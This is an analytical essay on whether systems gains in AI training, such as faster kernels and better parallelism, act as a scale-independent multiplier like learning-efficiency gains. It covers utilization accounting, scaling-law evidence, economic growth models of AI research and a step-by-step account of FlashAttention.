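# Kernel, parallelism and hardware-utilization gains in AI training: do they act as a multiplier independent of scale?

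## How chip time becomes a trained model

Training a large AI model is mostly multiplying large matrices, and developers spread this work over thousands of accelerator chips for weeks or months. Software can reduce the chip time needed in two ways. A learning-efficiency gain lets a model reach the same performance with fewer arithmetic operations. A systems gain lets the same chips do more useful operations per hour without changing the learning procedure. Most systems gains come from faster kernels (programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix product, on a chip) or from better parallelism (the division of one training run among many chips).

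Forecasters often merge the two into a single number for software and multiply the available hardware by it, as in semi-endogenous growth models, where research effort produces ideas and each further proportional improvement usually takes more effort. Merging them assumes that a systems gain gives the same multiplier in a small run as in a very large one. Whether this holds is a separate question from whether systems gains can continue without limit or whether they survive a change of chip. For example, a kernel could double training speed at every scale even if no further doubling were possible.

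### Two ways to halve a bill

Suppose two teams each plan a training run of 10²³ FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Both teams rent Nvidia H100 chips and start with software that reaches 20% of the chips' peak speed. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives that peak as 989.4 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. At 20% of that peak, each run takes about 140,000 chip-hours, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, whether or not they do useful work.

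The first team writes a faster kernel, and its chips now do useful arithmetic at 40% of their peak rate. The second team keeps its existing kernels but changes the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's parameters based on its errors. The second team's model then reaches the same performance with half the training data.

| | Training FLOP | Share of peak speed | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
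| Original plan | 1.0 × 10²³ | 20% | 140,000 |
| Faster kernel | 1.0 × 10²³ | 40% | 70,000 |
| Better optimizer | 0.5 × 10²³ | 20% | 70,000 |

Both teams now spend the same amount, but they get different models. The kernel team gets the model it had planned, with the same parameters up to rounding, because its chips did the same calculation faster. The optimizer team gets a different model of equal quality. For a run ten times as large, the kernel team needs to know whether its kernel still doubles the useful speed when many more chips have to exchange data. The optimizer team needs to know whether its method still halves the data needed when the model is bigger. Knowing one of these answers helps very little in predicting the other.

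The bookkeeping behind the table is an identity:

F = U × P × H

F is the number of FLOP the model requires, P the chips' stated peak speed, H the chip-hours (with P converted to FLOP per hour), and U the utilization, or model FLOP utilization in full: the operations the model requires per second, divided by the peak. To bring in the optimizer, let A be learning efficiency, the performance obtained per FLOP relative to some reference algorithm. Effective compute is then A × F, and substituting for F gives

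effective compute = A × U × P × H

On given hardware, software contributes the product S = A × U. The kernel team doubled U and the optimizer team doubled A, so S doubled for both. The equation holds by definition for a run of any size. The empirical question is how U and A, and improvements in them, change as runs grow.

### Measuring utilization

Engineers compute U from the number of FLOP per token and the rate at which a run processes tokens, which are the words or pieces of words in its training text.

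A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token in the forward pass, where it makes its prediction, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition (*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, 2022). Learning from the prediction takes two more matrix products of the same size in every layer: one carries the error back to the layer's input, and the other computes the correction to the layer's weights (Hu, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, 2026). Training therefore needs about 6N FLOP per token in total.

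The attention step, in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage, adds to this count because it multiplies intermediate results by each other, not by parameters. The usual formula adds 12 × layers × width × passage length FLOP per token. The 12 is two matrix products per layer × two FLOP for each pair of numbers multiplied × the same three passes.

Hu measured a model from the Llama 3 family with about 8 billion parameters, or 7.5 billion without the input embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers). Those 7.5 billion parameters require six FLOP each per token, or 45.0 billion. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and passages of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 12.9 billion, for a total of 57.9 billion. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, each chip processed 18,800 tokens per second, or 1.09 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. The chip's 16-bit peak is 2.5 × 10¹⁵, so U is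 about 44%. At that speed, a trillion tokens would take about 14,800 chip-hours and 5.8 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying U, P and H gives the same FLOP total.

Published utilization figures are less comparable than this tidy calculation suggests. Take attention. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves the attention term out, on the ground that it made up only about 2% of the FLOP in that training setup. In Hu's run it makes up 22%, and leaving it out would turn 44% into 34% without any change in what the chips did. The peak in the denominator matters too. Hu also trained with four-bit numbers, reached 37,200 tokens per second and reports a utilization of 86.3%, but that is a percentage of the 16-bit peak, while the four-bit format exists precisely because the chip multiplies faster in it. (The four-bit run also ended with a training loss 2.11% higher, so it was not a pure systems gain.)

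Utilization figures also differ in the time they cover. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for pretraining in steady state, but 18% averaged over all the steps the chips executed, because training ran slowly after each restart. Including the hours in which no step ran would lower the average further, and the developer pays for those hours too. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of the infrastructure behind language models, defines utilization in the standard way, but for Google's TPU chips its tool divides by only the time during which model arithmetic was running, which leaves out idle gaps. The identity holds for the chip-hours a developer pays for only if U is the average over every chip-hour in H, and developers often publish a higher figure than that average.

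Developers often have chips discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. By convention, model FLOP utilization excludes this recomputation because the model does not require the extra operations. Software that avoids recomputation therefore raises U even if the chips perform no more arithmetic per second than before.

### The scaling law and the compute-equivalent gain

What F buys is a lower loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a law with three parts: a floor that no model can get below, a term that shrinks as parameters increase, and a term that shrinks as data increases. Total training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. If a developer divides it well between the two, the shrinking terms combine, and what remains above the floor, the reducible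 loss, follows a power law:

reducible loss = k × F^(−α)

The exponent α is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, obtained 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. Other researchers, using a different tokenizer and data, got 0.154, which implies 90 times as much, so an exponent from one setup does not necessarily hold in another.

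On logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope −α. An improvement can change this line in two basic ways. If a new algorithm makes every FLOP twice as effective at every scale, 2F replaces F and the line shifts sideways, so reaching any given loss takes half as many FLOPs as before. If the new algorithm has a larger exponent, the line becomes steeper, and the horizontal distance between the old and new lines widens toward lower losses.

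The compute-equivalent gain measures that horizontal distance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to compare enhancements that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They estimated the compute C′ that an unenhanced model would need to match the performance of an enhanced model trained with compute C, then divided C′ by C. They did this for each enhancement at the scale used in the paper that introduced it, so the results give one number per technique and no information about other scales.

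Gundlach and colleagues express the gain from a new algorithm as a function of training compute, f(C), rather than a single number. The new algorithm trained with C/f(C) compute matches the old one trained with C. The gain is scale-invariant if f is the same at every C, and scale-dependent otherwise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an example in which a scale-invariant gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP is still 2 at 10²⁵, while a scale-dependent one might have grown to 1,000.

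Real cases of both seem to exist. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of several designs, none above about 30 million parameters, and fitted a line to each. The LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before the Transformer, had an exponent of 0.067 and the Transformer had 0.093, so the change from one to the other is a tilt. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less at 2.5. Setting the two power laws equal gives a gain f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain.

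Their comparison of optimizers gave the opposite result. AdamW, the usual choice for Transformers, beat plain stochastic gradient descent by a factor of 1.67 in a small model, and in a separate scaling experiment the lines for the two were close to parallel. The lines for the modern Transformer and a version without its post-2017 refinements were also close to parallel, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. "Scale-invariant" in practice means that no one saw a change in the gain over the range tested. Taken literally, the small difference between those exponents makes the gain grow by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, which would go unnoticed across their experiments but would compound to a factor of 2.4 between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

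Changes in slope are no easier to extrapolate. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, their estimate of the total algorithmic gain by 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860, with a central value of 3,360. The slope can also change with scale. In their calculations, two well-known rules for dividing compute between model size and data converge in efficiency as compute grows, then diverge.

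Much of the older literature assumed a sideways shift. Ho and colleagues did so in their main model and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Versions in which the exponents change over time fitted their historical data nearly as well, so we cannot really distinguish a shift from a tilt using that data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes a shift, in the line relating a model's measured capabilities to the logarithm of its training compute. It acknowledges that progress might have changed the slope instead and leaves the direct test for later work.

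### The same kernel in two units

All these results have FLOP on the horizontal axis, so they cannot show the gain from a faster kernel. If the old software runs at utilization U and the new software at U′, with the learning procedure unchanged, both need the same number of FLOP, F, to reach the target loss. The compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP is therefore F/F, which is exactly 1 for a pure systems gain of any size.

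The old software needs F/(U × P) chip-hours and the new software needs F/(U′ × P), so the chip-hour gain is U′/U. The kernel team raised utilization from 20% to 40%, a gain of 2. The optimizer team's gain is 2 whether measured in FLOP or chip-hours. If an improvement changes both learning and speed, its chip-hour gain is its FLOP gain multiplied by its utilization ratio.

With chip-hours on the axis, the scaling law reads

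reducible loss = k × (A × U × P × H)^(−α)

and a systems gain moves the line sideways just as a learning-efficiency gain does, provided that U′/U is the same for small and large runs. Here it is easy to go wrong. Utilization itself often falls as a run spreads over more chips that have to wait for each other's data: Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, saw it drop from 40% on 2 eight-chip machines to under 15% on 32 when they kept the amount of data per training step fixed. But a fall in U does not by itself make a systems gain scale-dependent. If a kernel takes a small cluster from 20% to 40% and a large one from 8% to 16%, the gain is 2 in both places. If it takes the large one from 8% to 10%, because waiting and not arithmetic was the problem there, the gain has shrunk to 1.25.

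In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from one kernel, FlashAttention, in both training steps and training time. FlashAttention computes exactly the same attention function as the standard method but moves less data in and out of the chip's slow memory. The researchers trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, with and without it. Measured by the steps needed to reach the baseline's loss, the gain was 1.06 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger. The 0.06 is probably noise, since the final losses differed by only 0.005. Training time fell from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger, gains of 1.28 and 1.51.

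They class FlashAttention as "compute-independent" because it saves time across model sizes and passage lengths. This is a weaker property than scale-invariance, which would require the same proportional gain at every scale, and the gains in their own two timings differ. Two models this small don't establish a trend, but they show that a test of whether a gain persists across scales should be separate from a test of whether its size stays constant.

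The units also get mixed in practice. Sanderson and colleagues treat FlashAttention consistently, reporting its formal gain as 1 and listing its speedup separately. For mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their parameters for each token, they give a gain of 7 to 11. The 11 comes from dividing the 30.84 million chip-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by the 2.788 million used for DeepSeek-V3. Because this is a ratio of chip-hours on two different chips, it combines any utilization gains by DeepSeek's engineers with any gains per FLOP from the architecture, and the two can't be separated from the ratio alone. Sanderson and colleagues do warn that the comparison has confounding factors.

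Whether a faster kernel counts as "algorithmic progress" depends on which resource is counted. Gundlach and colleagues count FLOP, so they exclude FlashAttention from their measurements and class it as saving time and energy. Ho and colleagues name FlashAttention among the field's innovations, but they estimate compute from parameters and tokens, and a faster kernel changes neither. A developer that doubled its utilization and used the freed chip-hours for a longer run would appear in their data as having more compute.

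## What growth models assume about software progress

Economists who model AI research usually describe the pace of software improvement with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. They value an improvement by multiplying software efficiency by training compute, and in doing so they assume that a gain is the same size at every scale.

### The Jones equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin with Jones's equation and extend it until AI systems do part of the research themselves. If R is research effort and Ȧ is the amount by which learning efficiency A rises per unit of time, then

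Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ determines how much progress increases when more people work on the problem at the same time. Doubling the number of people doubles progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β governs how past progress affects the next step, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

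Ȧ/A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is now a growth rate. When β is positive, the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as A rises. With constant effort, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before, so at β = 1 a team that needed one year for its first doubling needs two years for the next and four for the one after. If β were negative, growth would speed up even with constant effort, because each discovery would make later ones so much easier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, economists have found a clearly positive β in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software also suggest a positive β.

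Steady growth in A therefore requires steady growth in R. When both grow steadily, A grows λ/β times as fast as R. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. If the return is 1 and effort triples every year, A also triples every year. If effort then stops growing, A still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year.

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the same equation but replaces R with spending on software research. It writes β as φ and adds a constant for the baseline productivity of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats software as one sector in a network. Research in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and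 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

With several sectors, software's β alone no longer determines whether growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this depends on a matrix in which each entry gives the percentage by which 1% more of one stock (such as software or chips) speeds up the accumulation of another. Growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of this matrix exceeds 1.

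### What the symbols cover

A kernel engineer would have trouble finding her own work in these models, because the same letters mean different things.

Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Under that definition, a faster kernel does not affect A because it does not change the FLOP count. But their example is the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which they say has fallen by a factor of 700 since then. Training time also falls when utilization rises, so the example measures S, the product of A and U, along with any increase in the chips' peak speed. Later in the paper they give kernel efficiency as an example of a component of A, so in practice their A is S.

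In *GATE*, S has the narrower meaning of how many effective FLOP one FLOP is worth, which is A. Utilization has no symbol of its own. *GATE* prices compute by assuming that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10²² per year, which is almost exactly the chip's stated 16-bit peak sustained continuously. A team that raises its utilization from 20% to 40% therefore gains nothing in the model, because it has the same chips and each FLOP is worth the same as before. To count this gain, a modeler would have to redefine S as effective FLOP per FLOP of peak capacity, which is A × U. Even then, the estimates of past software progress that *GATE* cites omit utilization, because they measure the FLOP needed for a given performance.

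Writing the Jones equation for S also has a drawback. It treats optimizer and kernel research as one pool of effort with a single β, although the two kinds of idea may not get harder to find at the same rate.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues split software differently, giving inference (running a finished model) its own efficiency and improvement equation. Effective inference compute is inference efficiency times raw inference compute, and it matters for research because AI systems that do research run on it. A faster attention kernel could raise both training and inference efficiency.

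### Swapping algorithms for compute

Cunningham and colleagues let capability depend on effective compute alone:

capability = g(A × F)

Here g is an increasing function and F is training compute (T in the original notation). Since only the product matters, a 1% rise in A has the same effect as a 1% rise in F.

They rely on this when they ask whether AI research could speed itself up without more people or chips. Higher A makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort raises A. The growth of A accelerates if

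(λ/β) × (effect of capability on R) × (effect of A on capability) > 1

where each effect is a percentage change per 1% change in the cause. For the return to research, λ/β, they use 1, because A and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the effect of A on capability they use a measurement of something else, the effect of training compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, models gain about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. If every point stands for an equal proportional step in capability, the loop accelerates once an extra point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

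Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on a speedup that Anthropic's engineers reported for themselves. In a note for METR, an organization that assesses the risks of advanced AI, they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Part of the looseness comes from the swap, since the threshold would be 31% if A had only half the effect on capability that compute has.

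The swap is valid only if gains are the same at every scale, a condition that Cunningham and colleagues themselves note and call "scale-free". If an algorithm's gain grows with the size of the run, adding compute supplies more FLOP and also makes each one more effective. Raising A at a fixed run size only makes each FLOP more effective, so the two are no longer interchangeable.

The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the LSTM and the Transformer imply that a Transformer trained with F FLOP matches an LSTM trained with compute proportional to F^1.39. So 1% more FLOP gives a Transformer 1.39% more LSTM-equivalent compute, while a 1% rise in A, measured against the LSTM, gives exactly 1% more. An analyst who measured the effect of compute on Transformers and assumed that a 1% rise in A had the same effect would overstate the effect of algorithms by 39%.

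*GATE* lists the same weakness among its limitations, noting that effective compute cannot capture how improvements vary with scale. A direct test would compare how much capability has risen at training budgets of several sizes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the work behind the Epoch index, leaves that test for later.

### Evidence from small Transformers and LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption on language models much smaller than those in the index. They first replaced the modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older ones, one at a time. After retuning the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a fixed loss. The largest architectural gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the network's internal values to a stable range before each layer instead of after it.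 A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%.

These gains, measured separately, did not multiply. If they had, reverting four components together would have made the Transformer 3.55 times less efficient, but the lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to the two complete designs differed by a factor of only 1.33. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted lines gives 2.7, so part of the shortfall depends on the method. Still, estimating A by multiplying published gains will tend to give too high a figure, even if each gain is scale-invariant.

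The scaling experiments behind the two exponents varied the width of each design. The researchers trained all the models on the same web text with the same tokenizer, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They set the loss floor at 1.9 and fitted each line to the best results at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

On the fitted lines, an LSTM needs roughly 100 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 2.5 as to reach 3.4. Over that range, the Transformer's advantage grows from 7.9× to 29×. Extending both lines to 2017 compute levels, when the Transformer appeared, gives an advantage of 77×.

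Gundlach and colleagues then combined their lines with published estimates to reconstruct how much more efficient training became between 2012 and 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | Assumed not to |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

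Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total gain, and the scale-dependent changes account for 88%. That share may be too low, because they count mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2× gain, while other researchers have found that this gain grows with compute. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions might yield only about a 20× gain, less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to a decade of hardware improvement under Moore's law.

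Ho and colleagues estimated the total for the same years at 22,000×, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data might account for some of it. The first version of the Gundlach paper, from November 2025, had different numbers, and Forethought, a research group, still quotes a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 and a gap of 91× at 2017 compute.

The result also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share one design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even though the design does not change, because the gap widens as the runs get larger. It stays at 2× when the comparison is with an ordinary Transformer.

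This is a problem for the Jones equation as well as for the product, since the equation attributes every rise in A to research effort. If larger runs caused part of the measured rise, historical estimates of λ/β attribute to research some gains that came from compute. Progress would then slow more than those estimates imply once compute stopped growing. A gain of 20× over the 11 years to 2023 is only 1.3× a year. Replacing 3 with 1.3 in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, with research inputs still tripling each year, cuts the return to research from 1 to about 0.25. The periods and measures don't match, so this figure only indicates how large the effect could be.

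The totals are sensitive to the exponents and much less certain than the direction. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia chip, and the reconstruction extends lines that start at 10¹⁶ FLOP to budgets a million times larger. All the models read passages of only 128 tokens. The fitting error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning and data. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better training recipe for LSTMs might narrow the gap. One earlier study found a steeper line for Transformers than for LSTMs in acoustic models, but others found that architecture made little difference to the slope.

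The widening gap is hard to reconcile with a single multiplier, and it concerns the change that accounts for 72% of the reconstructed log gain. Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments show "conclusively" that the simple product is misspecified, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from models of this size.

### Progress on a fixed amount of compute

To show how much could depend on the product, Cunningham and colleagues set it beside an extreme alternative:

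capability = min(A, F) × F

where min picks the smaller of the two numbers. Let F be 10 in arbitrary units. Raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, just as the plain product A × F would. Raising A further to 1,000 does nothing, whereas the product would give 10,000. The better algorithms exist, but the runs are too small to benefit from them. More compute would now help twice over: with A at 1,000, doubling F to 20 raises capability from 100 to 400.

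F is measured in FLOP, not chips, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips could double F by doubling utilization. In this extreme case, capability would quadruple. Scale-dependent algorithms would make a systems gain more valuable than the product form implies, at least until utilization could rise no further.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how low-budget AI systems catch up with the frontier, treats the matter as less serious. It too represents algorithmic progress as a constant multiplier, but it argues that steeper exponents would not change its results because they only multiply another growth rate in the model by some factor. The LSTM and Transformer exponents show how this could work, since a Transformer makes LSTM-equivalent compute grow 1.39 times as fast as actual compute. The simplification is reasonable while compute keeps growing, but if compute stays constant,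 the steeper exponent produces no growth in LSTM-equivalent compute.

Forethought contrasts two pictures of research. In one, the improvements available to researchers do not depend on compute, and a given algorithm brings the same gain whenever they find it. In the other, larger runs make new improvements available and good algorithms easier to notice. For example, the Transformer's advantage at today's scale is so large that even a badly written one would beat a carefully tuned LSTM. If the second picture is right, past progress would overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed compute.

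But Forethought says the inference could also go the other way. If each level of compute has its own pool, experience with earlier pools is a poor guide to the next one, which might be unusually rich. Not all scale-dependent gains grow with scale, either. Forethought cites work in which filtering the training data helps small runs but harms sufficiently large ones. It considers scale dependence likely for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers but finds no conclusive evidence.

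Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that favor large runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would look for algorithms that work well at that scale, as academic groups already do to some extent. The historical record isn't enough to settle this, because compute grew throughout the period it covers.

The distinction between algorithmic and systems gains also matters for regulation. Forethought infers that a legal cap on the size of training runs would slow progress more than earlier estimates implied, because runs below the cap would gain less from new algorithms. If the cap is set in FLOP, systems gains do not weaken it, though they let a developer reach it with fewer chips.

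### The argument for systems gains

All the evidence against scale-free progress so far concerns loss per FLOP. This leaves room for an argument that systems gains fit the growth models better than learning-efficiency gains do. It has two premises:

1. A systems gain leaves the curve of loss against FLOP unchanged.
2. A systems gain multiplies useful FLOP per chip-hour by the same factor at every scale.

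If both are true, a systems gain shifts the curve of loss against chip-hours sideways by a constant distance, as the product form requires.

The premise about the loss curve is nearly true by definition. Because F = U × P × H, a 1% rise in U on the same chips over the same hours is a 1% rise in F. For any one run, the software gain can therefore be treated as added compute, and the slope from a scaling study is the right one to use. This holds even if the kernel helps other runs more or less than this one. The equivalence fails when a change affects learning as well as speed, as lower-precision arithmetic can.

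The growth models represent software progress with a single number, so they must assume that its gains don't depend on scale, which is an empirical claim. In *GATE*, an improvement in software efficiency applies to the entire existing stock of chips, whether they are running small experiments or the largest training run. If a kernel's gain shrinks on larger clusters, no single multiplier in such an equation can represent it.

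Some systems work does not resemble a multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues note that methods for dividing a model among chips make large-scale training more feasible. These methods do not help a model that fits comfortably on one chip, and when a model does not fit, there may be no slower baseline against which to measure a speedup.

Even if both premises hold, systems gains fit only part of what the models assume. In the Jones equation, a positive β slows the growth of A, but A can still rise to any level. Utilization can't exceed 100% of a chip's peak, so a run at 40% can improve by at most a factor of 2.5, which is why Cunningham and colleagues use kernels as their example of a low ceiling. *GATE* does add a maximum for software efficiency as a whole.

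The equation also has no term for ideas that lose their value over time. In *GATE*, chips lose about 30% of their value a year through wear and obsolescence, while software efficiency carries over in full to the chips that replace them. That is plausible for an optimizer that halves the data a model needs, since the mathematics is the same on any chip. But a kernel designed around one chip's memory may run poorly on its successor, and engineers may have to rewrite it just to regain the same utilization.

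## Faster kernels

Faster kernels are the easiest systems gain to compare between small and large runs, because a kernel runs on a single chip and its measured time excludes waiting for other chips.

### Why a running chip can stand idle

A chip does arithmetic only on numbers it has copied from a large, slow memory into a small, fast one next to its arithmetic units. On Nvidia's A100, according to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), the slow memory holds 40 to 80 GB and delivers 1.5 to 2.0 trillion bytes per second. The fast memory delivers about 19 trillion bytes per second but holds only about 20 MB in all, with 192 KB in each of the chip's 108 processing units.

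The A100's matrix units can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. If the slow memory delivers 1.5 trillion bytes per second, a kernel has to perform at least 208 FLOP for every byte it moves to keep those units busy. If it performs fewer, the units are idle part of the time because data arrives too slowly.

The number of FLOP a kernel performs per byte moved is its arithmetic intensity. The roofline model uses it to put an upper limit on a kernel's speed:

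attainable speed = min(peak speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line and then flattens, like a roof. Williams, Waterman and Patterson published the model in 2009 for multicore processors. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) cites it and a later version for graphics chips.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 137 billion FLOP and moves about 100 million bytes to or from memory, if each number moves only once. That is 1,365 FLOP per byte, so the operation is compute-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units limit its speed. Adding the same two matrices takes only one FLOP for every six bytes. At that ratio the A100 can't reach a thousandth of its peak, and faster arithmetic units would not help because the operation is memory-bound. The usual remedy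 is kernel fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel that loads the data once and performs them all before writing the result back.

### FlashAttention step by step

In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The chip compares every query with every key, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and averages the values with those weights:

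1. scores = queries × keys
2. weights = softmax(scores)
3. output = weights × values

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row. A model runs the three steps in many parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values.

Most of the memory traffic comes from the scores. In GPT-2 medium, a passage has 1,024 tokens and each query has 64 numbers, so one head has about 65,000 numbers in its queries but over a million scores. The standard implementation writes all the scores to slow memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values. FlashAttention avoids this traffic with two older techniques, tiling and recomputation.

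With tiling, the kernel loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values that fit in fast memory. It finishes with their scores before loading the next block, so the scores never reach slow memory. The softmax makes this difficult because it needs the sum over a whole row when the kernel has seen only part of it. It also needs the row's largest score, because subtracting that score first keeps the exponentials from overflowing.

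The kernel therefore keeps three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far, the sum of the exponentials, and the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials. When a later block contains a larger score, the kernel scales the two sums down to match and then adds the new terms.

For example, a row has scores 2, 1, 4 and 3 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40, split into blocks of two, and the calculation uses powers of 2 instead of e to keep the numbers round. The largest score in the first block is 2, so the exponentials are 1 and ½. Their sum is 1.5, and the weighted sum of the values is 10 + 10 = 20. The second block raises the largest score to 4, so the kernel multiplies both old totals by 2^(2−4), or ¼, and adds the new terms, which gives 0.375 + 1.5 = 1.875 and 5 + 30 + 20 = 55. The output is 55/1.875, or about 29.3. Processing all four scores at once gives exponentials of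 ¼, ⅛, 1 and ½, and the same two totals.

Training also uses the attention weights in the backward pass, which calculates how to correct the model. The standard implementation keeps them in slow memory until then. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the softmax totals, and recomputes each block of weights during the backward pass. This takes seven large matrix products in total instead of six, but it is faster because recomputing a block takes less time than fetching it. The extra memory grows in proportion to passage length, not to its square.

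Because the scaling factors cancel exactly, Dao and colleagues can prove that the output is the same function of queries, keys and values as in standard attention. Only the rounding differs. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) compared 16-bit kernels with a 64-bit reference and found an error of 0.00019 for two versions of FlashAttention and 0.00032 for standard attention, because FlashAttention keeps intermediate results at higher precision. When Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with and without their kernel, both models reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.2.

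### The gain seen through the roofline

Over the combined forward and backward passes for GPT-2 medium on an A100, FlashAttention cut traffic to slow memory from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a 5.7-fold speedup.

The usual formula gives about 825 billion FLOP for this workload. (Dao and colleagues report 66.6 billion, which is too low for the sequence length, number of heads and batch size of 64 that they state.) Standard attention therefore performs about 20 FLOP per byte, so the roofline limits it to 10% of peak, and it reached about 6%. FlashAttention performs about 187 useful FLOP per byte, which raises the limit to 90%, but it reached only about 36%. Memory traffic was the main limit on standard attention, but something else kept FlashAttention well below its roofline limit.

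Dao and colleagues also derived that, for a long passage of s tokens and a head of width h, standard attention moves an amount of data proportional to s², while FlashAttention moves an amount proportional to s²h²/M, where M is the size of the fast memory. They prove that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's growth rate for every size of fast memory. FlashAttention reduces data movement by a factor roughly proportional to M/h², so the saving depends on both the chip and the model.

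### Four versions for three chips

In *FlashAttention-2*, Dao (2023) tried to close the rest of the gap on the same A100. The chip performs only 19.5 trillion FLOP per second outside its matrix units, so each non-matrix operation takes as long as 16 matrix operations. Dao removed some of the non-matrix operations, for example by dividing by the softmax sum once at the end instead of after every block.

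He also changed how the kernel divides the work. The first version gave each head of each passage to one of the 108 processing units, which works well when there are at least about 80 such pieces. Long passages usually come in small batches, so many units were idle. Version 2 also splits each passage into blocks of queries and spreads these over the units. Inside each unit, it assigns different queries to different groups of threads, so the groups no longer have to exchange partial results. Version 2 ran about twice as fast as version 1, at up to 230 trillion FLOP per second, or 73% of the A100's peak.

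Dao then ran the same code on an H100, the next generation of chip. It reached up to 335 trillion FLOP per second, about 1.5 times its speed on the A100, but the H100's peak is 3.2 times as high, so the code's share of the peak fell to about 35%. Dao expected that using the H100's new instructions would make the code another 1.5 to 2 times faster.

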